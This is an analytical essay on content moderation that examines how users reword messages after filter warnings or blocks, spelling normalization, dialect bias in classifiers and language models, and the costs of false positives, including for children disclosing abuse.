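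A language model can make many mistakes even when it sees the surrounding conversation. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded about 2.04 million chat messages from 105,214 users in four popular Roblox games in 2024 and 2025. They divided the chat into blocks of 50 messages and had two people label a sample of 1,967 English blocks, of which 287 were unsafe. The best of four language models caught 71% of the unsafe blocks, but only about 32% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. Some of these false positives were by design, because the researchers counted a block as flagged unless the model called it "absolutely safe".

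### What people do after a warning

A platform can also watch what someone does when a filter flags their writing. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week experiment on Twitter with 219,052 users who had written a reply that an algorithm classified as offensive. Half of them saw a warning before the reply was posted and could edit it, delete it or send it unchanged.

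OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for news sites, tried a similar warning in 2020. Simon, in *OpenWeb tests the impact of "nudges" in online discussions*, reports the results, which are in the last column here:

| Reaction to the warning | Twitter, share of warned replies | OpenWeb, share of warned users |
|---|---|---|
| Sent it unchanged | 69% | 36% |
| Edited it | 22% | 34% |
| Gave up | 9% | 12% |
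| Tested the system by reposting | Not reported | 18% |

The OpenWeb figures come from the company itself. When OpenWeb extended the warnings to 41 publishers, it found similar behavior in January 2021, with 33% of users editing and 30% posting anyway.

People edit their replies in different ways after a warning. Katsaros and colleagues compared 100 edited replies with the originals. In 37, the writer had made the reply less offensive. In 23, the writer had left the offensive part essentially unchanged, and in 18, the writer had disguised a profanity, for example with asterisks. If those 100 were typical, about 4% of all warned replies ended up with a disguised profanity.

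Some of those people may have added the asterisks out of politeness, to comply with the warning they had just read about their language. They had no need to evade the algorithm, because they could have sent the original. Simon describes another group of users who changed the wrong part of a comment, probably because they didn't understand what the system had flagged. Their edits would look like stubbornness to anyone who assumed they did understand.

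Twitter users' first reaction to a warning also did little to predict whether they would keep writing offensive replies. People who triggered the algorithm once during the experiment and people who triggered it five or more times both canceled their first flagged reply 11% of the time, and they edited it at similar rates.

Researchers would need to compare the reactions of people who were flagged correctly and people who were flagged by mistake to learn whether a reaction can reveal a wrong flag. The Twitter experiment came close to making this comparison. Before it began, annotators had judged 5% of a sample of flagged replies not to be toxic, but Katsaros and colleagues didn't report separately how the writers of harmless replies reacted to the warning. If both groups reword equally often, rewording can't show whether a flag was correct.

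### Rewording after a block on Roblox

A block gives people a stronger reason to reword than a warning they can ignore. Roblox's filter replaces disallowed text with hash marks, and Kaushik and colleagues found this masking in 88,273 lines of chat, or about 4.3%. To study evasion, they chose users with at least seven masked messages and closely read 12,612 messages from 94 of them. After the filter masked something, these users restated it in other words or spellings, or spread it over several messages. Some kept trying new versions to learn what the filter allowed.

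This is good evidence that some people work around the filter, and that a system judging each message separately can miss it. But the researchers selected people with many masked messages because they expected those people to evade more. They also stopped reading once they no longer found new methods. They wanted to catalog the methods, so the study can't show what share of all masked users reword their messages, let alone what share do so for a bad reason.

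The researchers recorded the chat after moderation, so they couldn't see the words behind the hash marks either. They had to infer the hidden text from what was still visible and what the user typed next. If the filter masks a child's harmless dialect word and the annoyed child then types an insult, a reader could easily conclude that the hidden word was that insult.

The study didn't check whether each masking decision was correct. Many of the players were children who make spelling mistakes and use slang that the researchers might not know. The software that read the text off a screen also added mistakes. To correct for these software errors, the researchers treated usernames that were more than 90% alike as the same person, so they may occasionally have combined two players' messages.

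### Repair or evasion?

Someone whose ordinary speech is wrongly blocked has every reason to say it another way. What matters for enforcement is whether the original broke a rule and whether the new version does:

| Original message | New version | What the writer did |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Allowed | Repaired a message that the filter had wrongly blocked |
| Forbidden | Allowed | Complied with the rule |
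| Forbidden | Forbidden, with the same meaning | Evaded the filter to break the rule |
| Allowed | Forbidden | Broke a rule only after the block, perhaps out of anger |

A platform that punished all rewording would punish people who repaired an allowed message for the filter's mistake.

The Roblox examples show why the restored meaning matters. In one, the filter masks a player's first name and the player gives it again in a different sentence. In another, a player asks for the phone number of someone who has just said they are young, and keeps asking after the filter masks the request. Both players repeated something the filter had blocked, and a strict rule about personal details might cover both, but the second case is far more alarming. In a third, the player finally gets across that they want to die. That player needs help, and suspending their account for evasion could cut them off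 from it.

To apply the table, a platform needs a reviewer or model that can understand both versions. A filter that misread romanized Bangla the first time will probably misread the rewording too, so it would be better to send both versions to someone who reads romanized Bangla.

A platform can also make intent easier to judge by identifying the blocked word and explaining the rule, because someone who then disguises the same insult has less excuse. But this also shows evaders exactly which word to change.

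Chatbots have the same problem when they refuse a request. A user might ask how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, get no answer, and then explain that the question is for a chemistry class. That may be true or a cover story. Ferrao and colleagues list educational framing among the ways people hide malicious requests, but students also have real educational questions.

### Counting repeated attempts

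One ambiguous rewording is weak evidence of intent, so operators often count attempts. OpenWeb lets publishers suspend users who repeatedly try to post a rejected comment. *Posting Content and Comments*, design advice from the Anti-Defamation League, recommends limiting how many times people can try to fix a comment and making them wait between tries. A suspension can do much more harm than a short wait to someone who was wrongly blocked.

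Counting blocks is unfair if the filter makes more mistakes with some people's writing. Suppose it wrongly masks 1% of one child's harmless messages and 3% of another's, because it handles the second child's dialect badly. If each child sends 500 harmless messages and the mistakes are independent, the first has about a 24% chance of reaching seven masked messages, the minimum in the Roblox study, and the second has about a 99% chance. These error rates are invented, but the calculation shows how a small difference in them can make one child much more likely to look like a repeat offender.

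A filter's mistakes on the same person's writing are often not independent. If it wrongly flags a word that someone uses every day, it may block them every day, and the tenth block is almost no more evidence of intent than the first. Ten attempts to restore one clearly forbidden message are much stronger evidence, because by then the writer has probably understood what the filter is blocking.

Kaushik and colleagues recommend using a slower, more capable model, possibly with human help, once a user has had a certain number of messages masked. This could help people with unusual spelling, since a better model might detect the filter's mistakes. But Kaushik and colleagues also suggest sharing information about users across games, so someone blocked in one would face stricter moderation in another. That would spread the first filter's mistakes to places where nobody had seen the original messages.

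### The privacy cost

To compare people's writing with their past writing, a platform has to keep and analyze a record of how they write. Spelling can suggest someone's native language, home region, ethnicity or dyslexia, which they may not have chosen to disclose. It could also help link an anonymous account to a person's main one. That would be useful against a banned harasser who returns, but dangerous for a gay teenager who keeps a second account hidden from their family.

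The Roblox researchers took considerable precautions with their data. They judged it impractical to get consent from the players, many of them children, and obtained approval from an ethics board. They replaced usernames with pseudonyms, ran the language models on their own computers and stored the raw recordings on a drive with no network connection. A company that built writing profiles for all its users would have far more data to protect.

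A platform could reduce the risk by keeping only counts of how someone spells certain words and deleting them after a few weeks. Even those counts could be sensitive if the words concerned suicide or sex. Alternatively, the platform could check a user's history only when they appeal a block and agree to the check. People who habitually use nonstandard spellings could then clear themselves with their past messages, and the platform wouldn't need to profile everyone in advance. New users would still have no past messages to show.

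## Can a system judge the meaning whatever the spelling?

If a filter treated a message the same way however it was written, a platform would have less reason to study people's past spelling to tell whether they were trying to evade the filter. "Hlp plzz" and "help please" would both pass, and a threat would be caught in Bangla script, in Latin letters or with a Cyrillic letter in the middle. Developers can aim for this by converting text to a standard form before filtering it, which is called normalization, or by training the filter on several written forms of each message.

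### How normalization works

Bhalerao and colleagues' pipeline for detecting engagement bait on Facebook starts by cleaning up characters. It joins runs of single letters, so "l i k e" becomes "like". It then deletes any symbol that separates all the letters of a word, as in "l.i.k.e". Next, it replaces look-alike characters with plain Latin ones, using a public Unicode list and 38 custom combinations, such as "/\\" for "A".

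These rules can't repair "plwase", and correcting a word by its spelling alone is risky. Bhalerao and colleagues count 26 English words that are one character away from "like", including an antisemitic slur. Their pipeline therefore doesn't choose a correction. It represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, and gives similar spellings similar vectors. To do this, it compares the word with about 385 reference words:

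similarity = length of the shorter word / edit distance

Edit distance is the number of letters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. (Identical words, whose edit distance is zero, get a score of twice their length.) Here are the scores for three reference words chosen as an illustration:

| Word | "lease" | "like" | "share" |
|---|---|---|---|
| please | 5 | 1 | 1.25 |
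| plwase | 2.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

A small neural network turns these scores into the final vector. It learned from 40,000 Facebook posts which words tend to appear near each other, so the vector reflects both spelling and meaning. When a word from those posts was misspelled by hitting a neighboring key, its vector moved, on average, only 1.5% of the distance between two random words. The figure was 23% for FastText, an established method that builds vectors from short runs of letters.

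### Did the pipeline work?

Bhalerao and colleagues tested classifiers on ordinary posts and on posts in which software had altered nearly every word. These are the AUC scores:

| Method | Unaltered posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| New vectors, with character clean-up | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| FastText, without clean-up | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| FastText, with clean-up | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The paper's abstract compares the top two rows and gives FastText's score on altered posts as 0.64. The new pipeline lost much less accuracy when the spelling changed, but it was weaker on unaltered posts. An operator whose users mostly write normally might reasonably prefer FastText.

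However, only one of the methods in that comparison used the clean-up rules. With the same rules, FastText did better than the new vectors on both kinds of post. Most of the benefit seems to come from simple character repairs, which did not reduce accuracy on unaltered English posts.

Rules that replace look-alike letters could do more harm in other languages. The Russian word "сор", meaning "litter", consists entirely of letters that look Latin, so replacing them produces "cop". To leave Russian words alone, the rules would need to act only on words that mix alphabets.

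### When normalization changes the meaning

Some normalization rules turn harmless text into something offensive. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a system for detecting toxic game chat that converts "4" to "a", "5" to "s" and "7" to "t" before it looks for toxic words. Those rules would turn "room 455" into "room ass". They would also corrupt Arabizi words that contain "7", such as "7abibi", which would become "tabibi".

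*NLPR@SRPOL at SemEval-2019 Task 6 and Task 5* (2019) describes a classifier with a dictionary of spelling variants, which lists "455" as "ass". The dictionary also converts some respellings of the n-word that end in "-a" to the "-er" form, which can turn a friendly greeting into a slur.

General spelling correctors have different problems. They typically look for common words within a small edit distance, and *Analysis of Named Entity Recognition and Linking for Tweets* (2014) points out that a distance of two is enough to remove "un-" or "in-" and reverse a word's meaning. A corrector could turn "unsafe" into "safe". It can also change an unusual family name into a more common one. Ye and colleagues tested four correctors, including ones from Google and Bing, on disguised spellings that people had used online, and concluded that such tools needed to improve.

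Ignoring a spelling distinction can help a filter even when the distinction affects meaning. *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (2026) describes a system that strips the tone marks from Yorùbá, a West African language, so that it treats marked and unmarked spellings alike. This is a sensible way to handle ordinary messages, because people do write Yorùbá without the marks. But "ọkọ" means "husband" and "ọkọ̀" means "vehicle", and once the marks are gone, the system has to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart, even when the writer spelled the word precisely.

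Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Phonemizing User-Generated Text*, measured how often normalization changes a filter's verdict. They ran an OpenAI moderation model from 2024 on 18,373 English, Vietnamese and Korean sentences, in their original form and with the nonstandard words converted. People had supplied or checked most of the conversions, so the results show what happens when normalization works fairly well:

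| Language | Flagged in original form | Flagged after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Vietnamese | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Korean | 12.9% | 12.9% |

The verdict changed for only 385 sentences, or 2.1%. The totals imply that normalization led the model to flag 248 sentences it had passed and to pass 137 it had flagged. Some of the newly flagged sentences may contain abuse that the spelling had hidden, and some of the newly passed ones may have been false positives, but nobody labeled which verdicts were right. The change in Korean was small partly because the researchers chose to leave most Korean slang as it was.

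A platform could run both versions of each message through the filter and send a person the messages that get different verdicts. At the rate in this test, that would be about 21 messages in every thousand, although automatic normalization would probably produce more disagreements. Jeon and colleagues, who focus mainly on text-to-speech software, found that two automatic normalizers cut pronunciation errors on nonstandard English words from 29.8% to about 18%. But errors on standard words rose from 5.2% to about 14%, because the normalizers also changed words that were already right.

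### Words that are too new to normalize

A normalizer also has to identify a word's current meaning. "Ig" can stand for "I guess" or "Instagram", and only the sentence shows which. A lookup table can't normalize words it doesn't contain. The table that Jeon and colleagues built from their training sentences contained 71% of the nonstandard words in their English test sentences and 83% in Vietnamese, but only 25% in Korean. Adding 491 English entries generated by a language model reduced the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

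New slang can make up a large share of the language a filter has to process. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examines abuse among fans of otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. On the Chinese platform Weibo, community slang and memes accounted for 26% of the toxic words and phrases. The paper proposes a weekly update in which software collects newly common words, a language model judges whether they are toxic in context, and people review the candidates.

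It also proposes converting Chinese text to pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, to find words that sound like known insults. This could catch many disguises, but many Mandarin words sound alike, so the filter would still need to check whether the harmless reading fits the sentence. The paper predicts that these steps will reduce misses but doesn't report a test of them.

### Training on the same message in several forms

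A filter can learn to handle different spellings directly, without converting them first. Kabir and colleagues trained a classifier, BanglaShield, on 7,172 prompts, each given in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in a code-mixed version, with the same label for all three. None of the test prompts appeared in training in any form, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognizing a prompt it had seen in another script.

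BanglaShield has 237 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. That makes it less than 1% of the size of the largest Gemma 4 model in the comparison, and cheap enough to check every message. It sorts prompts into four labels: safe, offensive, harmful and severe. The researchers scored it by macro-F1, which starts with a separate F1 for each label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

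On romanized prompts, BanglaShield's F1 was 97.9 for safe, 79.9 for offensive, 79.5 for harmful and 80.1 for severe, for a macro-F1 of 84.4. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the four scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Recall is the share of prompts with a given label that the classifier found.

Training on one script taught the classifier little about the other:

| Training prompts | Macro-F1, Bangla script | Macro-F1, romanized |
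|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 39.4 |
| Romanized only | 44.7 | 80.2 |
| All three forms | 87.8 | 84.4 |

The full version labeled 81.7% of the test prompts correctly in all three forms, while none of the six language models exceeded 45.9%. It labeled no more than 1% of unsafe prompts as safe in any form. Part of its advantage comes from having learned these datasets' labeling rules, which the language models were not given. But the 39.4 and 84.4 figures both come from BanglaShield, so the gap between them is good evidence that a filter needs romanized examples to judge romanized text.

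The evidence on false positives is much weaker. Of the 698 safe test prompts, 576 were templated product complaints, and BanglaShield correctly passed all of these in every form. The published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 17 safe prompts in Bangla script and 24 in Latin letters, or 2% to 3% of all the safe prompts. However, all of the mistakes were among the other 122, so the false positive rate for those was about 14% in Bangla script and 20% in Latin letters. Some of the 122 were deliberately ambiguous, and ordinary chat might be easier. Still, someone who runs a Bangla chatbot for anything besides customer complaints should expect a false positive rate above 2% to 3%.

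The same translation model produced the romanized text for both training and testing, which is another reason for caution. People romanize the same Bangla word in several ways, and BanglaShield may have learned mainly that model's spellings.

Paired training also seems to help less when the changes are irregular. When Bhalerao and colleagues trained FastText on a mixture of altered and unaltered posts, without character clean-up, its AUC on altered posts rose only from 0.64 to 0.65. Their software picked at random from ten kinds of change for each word, which produces far more combinations to learn than a single program's romanization of Bangla.

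### Who decides that two versions mean the same?

The same approach could help with dialect. A developer could pair messages in African American English (AAE) with standard English versions and train the filter to give both the same label. Someone would first have to choose that label, and Sap and colleagues found that annotators are less likely to call an AAE tweet offensive if they know its likely dialect.

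Labeling with language models would be cheaper but wouldn't remove the bias. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models AAE and standard English versions of the same 20 short messages. Eighteen of the models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often than the standard English ones, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 were more likely to label the AAE versions angry. Twenty messages are a small sample, and Törnberg constructed the AAE versions from a list of grammatical features. But the direction of the bias was so consistent across models that switching to another one is unlikely to solve the problem.

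*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides a larger test on real tweets. Software translated AAE tweets into standard English and back, and six models labeled the sentiment of all three versions as positive, negative or neutral. To exclude many translation errors, the researchers looked at tweets for which a model gave the original and the back-translated AAE the same label. The standard English versions of these tweets still got a different label 13% to 48% of the time, depending on the model. A filter built on these models could easily have the same inconsistency, though it would judge safety rather than sentiment.

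The researchers reduced the inconsistency without retraining the models. They measured the average difference between a model's internal activity on AAE and on standard English, then added a multiple of that difference at four of the model's layers while it ran. In a separate set of tweets, this lowered the share of labels that changed with dialect from 18–43% to 13–36%, depending on the model. Even the best model still changed its label for about one tweet in eight.

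According to the paper, translating AAE into standard English before the filter judges it erases the dialect instead of removing the bias against it. The models already tend to switch to standard English unprompted. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

How much the objection matters depends on how the translation is used. If a chatbot edits a user's message this way, it replaces the user's voice, and the paper cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. A filter could instead translate a private copy, judge it and delete it, leaving the original message unchanged. That would be much less intrusive, but the translation could still remove information the filter needs, such as the difference between the two forms of the n-word.

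Systems that are better at reading disguised words can also harm people who disguise them for good reasons. Bhalerao and colleagues warn that some people alter text to protect themselves from surveillance or repressive governments, and they urge anyone using these methods to consider the ethics first. A normalizer that recovers "#MeToo" from the Chinese words for "rice" and "bunny" would be very useful to a censor.

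### Judging what a message does

A correctly spelled message can still mislead a filter that relies on vocabulary. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* gives the example "don't tell your mum about our chats". If a 13-year-old receives this message, the sender may be an adult stranger isolating the child in order to abuse them, or an older sibling planning a surprise present. Normalizing the spelling can't distinguish the two cases because the messages are identical.

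The paper proposes that filters look for harmful acts, such as demanding secrecy, extracting money or cutting someone off from their family. These acts occur in every language, though the words for them differ. The paper also describes earlier research on grooming, which found that offenders relied on praise, small talk and questions about a child's day, none of which a word list would catch.

The paper makes two testable predictions. A filter that recognizes acts should rank harmful messages above harmless look-alikes about as well as an individual native speaker can, in every language it covers. Among filters that do this well, those that recognize acts should also perform more consistently across languages than those that rely on wording. The paper doesn't test either prediction on a filter of the kind it proposes, because suitable test sets for grooming, coercion and scams don't yet exist.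 It found that five existing systems usually fell short of native speakers at spotting hate speech, but that doesn't show that a different design would do better.

Some evidence also suggests that better training examples could fix part of the problem without a new design. The paper describes a 2021 test in which four hate speech models correctly classified almost all harmless swearing but only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs. The explanation given is that the models had seen plenty of friendly swearing in training but very few friendly slurs.

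A filter that recognizes acts still has to interpret the language, and someone still has to decide which acts count as harmful, a judgment that can vary between cultures. The filter also needs information about who is speaking to whom and what they said earlier. Reading whole conversations to protect children from grooming would expose a lot of ordinary private talk to analysis.

### What is left for intent to decide?

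If a filter could reliably work out what a message means and does, it could usually decide whether to show the message without determining why the writer spelled it that way. It would keep a grieving person's post that said either "suicide" or "unalive", and remove a threat even if the writer had disguised it or written it in their everyday dialect.

A mild response can work the same way for everyone, as Roblox's rephrasing of profanity does. Notebookcheck reports that the feature started in chats for age-checked users and gives the company's own example, which changes "Hurry TF up!" to "Hurry up!"

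Intent matters more when a platform penalizes the person as well as acting on the message. A user who keeps disguising words after a clear explanation gives the platform better grounds for suspension than one who writes a single insult in their usual spelling. But if the filter catches every disguise, the attempts do little damage, and the platform can wait for strong evidence before it suspends anyone.

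Even good normalization doesn't show whether the writer intends harm. A moderator deciding whether to call the police still needs to know whether "I'm going to kill you" was a joke, and the spelling is unlikely to help much with that.

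## What does it cost to treat unusual spelling as a threat sign?

Software can detect unusual spelling easily, so an operator may be tempted to flag it without working out what a message means. How often such flags are right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all messages that really are what the system is looking for. Suppose that a platform receives 1,000,000 messages and 1% of them are evasive. Suppose also that 80% of the evasive messages look unusual, as do 15% of the ordinary ones. If the platform flags every message that looks unusual, these invented numbers give the following result:

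| | Looks unusual (flagged) | Looks standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary | 148,500 | 841,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 156,500 | 843,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8,000 of the 156,500 flags are correct, a precision of 5.1%. The cue finds most of the evasive messages, but there are 99 ordinary messages for each evasive one, so the wrong flags far outnumber the correct ones. Even a correct flag means only that the writer was trying to get past a filter, and some of the 8,000 messages would come from people like the grieving writer who types "unalive".

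### The same cue in two communities

In a hypothetical example, two communities each send 100,000 messages. In both, 1% of messages are evasive, and the filter classifies 80% of those as unusual. It also classifies 60% of ordinary messages as unusual in one community, where many people write in dialect or romanize their language, but only 5% in the other.

| Ordinary messages that look unusual | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
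|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 800 | 59,400 | 1.3% | 1.3 |
| 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 13.9% | 16 |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a cue appears in evasive messages than in ordinary ones. Here it is 80% ÷ 60%, or about 1.3, in one community and 80% ÷ 5%, or 16, in the other. It shows how much the cue should change a moderator's mind:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

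If 1% of messages are evasive, the odds that any one message is evasive start at 1 to 99. A likelihood ratio of 16 raises them to 16 to 99, a probability of 16 ÷ 115, or 13.9%. A ratio of 1.3 barely changes them. Unusual spelling is therefore moderate evidence of evasion in the community where it is less common, but almost no evidence where it is more common. The two communities evade filters equally often, yet people in the one with more unusual spelling get 12 times as many wrong flags.

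A platform that applied the average ratio (80% ÷ 15%, or 5.3) to everyone would be too suspicious of one community and not suspicious enough of the other. To correct this, it would need to know how each sender's community usually writes.

Combining cues can help only if they provide separate evidence. Two independent cues with a ratio of 16 each would have a combined ratio of 256, enough to raise the probability from 1% to 72%. But digits inside words and missing vowels aren't independent in Arabizi because both are part of how people ordinarily write it, so multiplying their ratios would count the same habit twice.

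### How rare are harmful messages on a real platform?

There is no good estimate of how common evasion is, but hate speech data suggests how rare a filter's targets can be. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. If 0.29% of messages were evasive, the precision in the million-message example would fall from 5.1% to 1.5%.

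Hate speech classifiers also have trouble with such low base rates. Tonneau and colleagues tested several, including Perspective, and found no threshold that caught most of the hate with high precision. Some mistakes involved spelling or context, but a bigger problem was rude language that didn't attack a protected group. Such language made up 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of scores.

The classifiers were more useful for ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Given the base rate, roughly one in every 22 tweets in that group would be hateful, and a score in this range would have a likelihood ratio of about 16. Such a score is only as strong a sign as unusual spelling in the more favorable of the two invented communities. The commercial filter that Tuzhykov tested would do better, with a precision of about 41% at a base rate of 1%, if its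 results on AI-written English messages held for real ones.

### What wrong flags cost people

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024 and estimated that one to two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. That implies hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

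Small percentages can still represent many people. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content that quarter, out of hundreds of billions of posts and other items. For comparison, 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. This is why the company also tracks the number of mistakes, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). A bug more than doubled that number for a very brief period in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

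An overall precision figure can also hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose 2% of removals affect people who write in one dialect, and half of those removals are wrong. If precision is 92% for everyone else, the overall figure is still 91%. Meta measures precision separately for each type of harm because it removes far more spam than violent threats, and the results for spam would otherwise obscure those for threats. The same reasoning supports measuring precision by dialect and script. Meta acknowledges that its labelers sometimes make mistakes. Those who check the removals would need to know the dialect, because a labeler who misreads it the same way the filter does will count a wrong removal as correct.

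People can lose income or the chance to speak when moderation software removes their content by mistake. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) describes small business owners who lost revenue in 2020 when Facebook's software removed their seemingly innocuous advertisements. The owners didn't know why, so they couldn't prevent it from happening again. Black activists reported that Facebook had deleted posts about their own experiences of racism, and activists and journalists in the Middle East said that it had removed their accounts after its software mistook their posts for support for terrorism. These examples come from news reports, and nothing in them suggests that spelling was the cause. But a business owner whose advertisement is removed because of a dialect word would also lose income, and may be just as unsure why.

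Wrongful removals can discourage people from posting and turn them against the platform. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, cites research showing that wrongful censorship of content about disability led people to censor themselves and withdraw from platforms. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), an analysis of Arabic posts that Facebook removed, describes how users who believed the company was removing their content unfairly gave its app one-star ratings in large numbers. Those ratings show that many people were angry, but not what share of users had lost trust.

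People may also keep posting but change how they write. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) presents a mathematical model of users who adapt to a filter. It measures lost freedom of speech by how many users the filter excludes, and treats changing a post to comply with the platform's guidelines as beneficial. Treating the change as beneficial is reasonable when someone removes an insult. But if an African American English (AAE) speaker switches to standard English because a filter keeps blocking their posts, the model would record no loss of speech, although the speaker has given up their usual way of writing.

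### Children who mention harm in passing

A wrong flag can be especially damaging when the message is a request for help. Egal and Taskin, whose audit found no safety category for children who disclose abuse, sorted 174 categories from 17 systems, policies and benchmarks by what each definition describes:

| Subject of the definition | Categories |
|---|---|
| The model's output | 104 |
| The user's intent | 25 |
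| The user's own situation or the effect on them | 15 |
| Too little information to tell | 30 |

Of the 15 categories about the user, ten concern harm from the AI system, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. One concerns users who may hurt themselves, two concern children who reveal private information, and two don't specify where the harm comes from. A message about being hit at home could therefore match only a category meant for something else, such as violent content. Egal and Taskin also point out that the classifiers they audited produce flags meant for blocking, filtering or refusing, so even a correct detection could silence the child.

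In August 2026 they tested six consumer chatbots with five invented conversations. In one, a child who wants help with science homework apologizes for a slow reply and says they were outside until 1 because "mums bf was in a mood again". Five of the chatbots expressed sympathy and returned to the homework, and the sixth ignored the remark. None of the 30 responses included the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. Seven treated the situation as a safety issue and suggested somewhere to get help. Six of those seven came in the most explicit conversation, about a friend whose father pulled her hair.

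The chatbots had no obvious trouble with "mums bf", and the test included no versions in standard spelling, so it doesn't show that spelling affected the responses. But a spelling filter might interrupt messages like the ones tested. Children often reveal abuse gradually while they test whether the listener can be trusted. If they get a refusal, they may not try again, whereas a gamer whose joke is blocked may simply reword it.

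### What it costs in security

Wrong flags use up reviewers' time. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per message (another invented number), checking all 156,500 flags would take about 1,300 hours, or almost 10 minutes for each evasive message found. That average would be less than 4 minutes in the community where 5% of ordinary messages look unusual, and almost 38 minutes in the one where 60% do.

Platforms already have too few reviewers for some languages. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by likely hatefulness and early engagement, and people review the highest-ranked ones first. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this would prevent an average of only 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages. Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would remain effectively unmoderated. German would need about 1,000 moderators for a large reduction, and Arabic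 at least ten times as many. A spelling flag that reacted to Arabizi would therefore send Arabic reviewers even more posts, most of them harmless.

Evaders can also change tactics. The eating-disorder communities that adopted innocent hashtags no longer needed to misspell. If half of the evaders whose messages look unusual switched to standard spelling, only 40% of evasive messages would look unusual, and precision in the million-message example would fall to 2.6%. In the community where 60% of ordinary messages look unusual, the likelihood ratio would fall below 1, so unusual spelling would be slight evidence that a message was *not* evasive.

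Meanwhile, harmless users may start to disguise words, as the TikTok and Douyin creators did. If this raised the share of ordinary messages that look unusual from 15% to 25%, precision would fall further, to 1.6%. The filter would also have to interpret more coded text, and Fillies and colleagues found that language models detect less misinformation as the amount of coded text rises.

A platform may also lose useful information from its users. Meta now relies more on user reports to find less severe violations, and people whose own posts keep disappearing may be less willing to report someone else's.

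### The case for using the signal

Despite these drawbacks, unusual spelling is still worth checking for. In the original example, a flagged message is five times as likely to be evasive as one chosen at random. Checking for odd characters takes little computing power, so a platform can check every message and send the unusual ones to a better model. That model could catch a misspelled threat that a small one had confidently passed. If it finds a message harmless, the writer need never notice the extra check.

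Some character tricks are also much stronger evidence of evasion than a missing vowel. Suppose that 5% of evasive messages have an invisible character between every two letters of an English word, but only 1 in 100,000 ordinary messages do. These invented rates give a likelihood ratio of 5,000. Among a million messages, the platform would flag 500 evasive ones and about 10 ordinary ones, a precision of 98%. It would miss the other 95% of evasive messages, so this check could only supplement others. The platform also wouldn't need to treat the invisible characters as a threat, because software can remove them and check the remaining text.

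The best argument for accepting wrong flags is that a miss can be much worse. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's platforms sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to Meta, more than 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as adults soliciting sexual images from them. These figures cover only cases that Meta found, and they don't show how many involved disguised words. But if a spelling check exposed even a few more cases, many people would accept a lot of unnecessary checking.

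A simple rule shows how much. Flagging is worthwhile if

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a wrong flag > number of wrong flags ÷ number of right flags

In the million-message example, about 19 flags are wrong for each one that is right, so flagging is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 19 times as much harm as a wrong flag. The figure is about 6 in the community where 5% of ordinary messages look unusual and 74 where 60% do. If only a quarter of evasive messages are harmful, the overall figure rises from 19 to 77, because catching a harmless evader prevents no harm. A missed grooming message easily does 77 times as much harm as a second reading by software. It's much harder to argue that catching one such message justifies suspending 77 people who did nothing harmful.

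### Matching the response to the evidence

The right response therefore depends on how strong the evidence is and what a mistake would cost:

| Evidence | Reasonable response | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual spelling alone | Check the message with a better model or someone who knows the language | Computing or staff time |
| A possible harmful meaning | Ask what the writer means, or hold the message briefly for review | Annoyance and delay |
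| A clear violation | Remove the message, explain why and allow an appeal | A lost post |
| Repeated disguising of clearly forbidden messages after an explanation | Limit or suspend the account | Lost contacts, income or access to help |

The response should also depend on the possible harm. A platform might hold a message that could be an adult arranging to meet a child, but deliver an equally ambiguous insult and review it only if someone reports it. Meta has made a similar distinction since January 2025. It still searches for illegal and severe violations itself, but relies more on reports for less severe ones.

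A clarifying question is milder than a refusal, but it is still unequal treatment if a chatbot asks AAE speakers to explain themselves more often than other users. The wording also matters, because "Are you trying to get around our rules?" accuses the user, while "What happened?" lets them decide what to say next. A child who has just mentioned a violent adult at home needs the second kind of question. Automatically alerting a parent could be dangerous, since that parent may be the violent adult.

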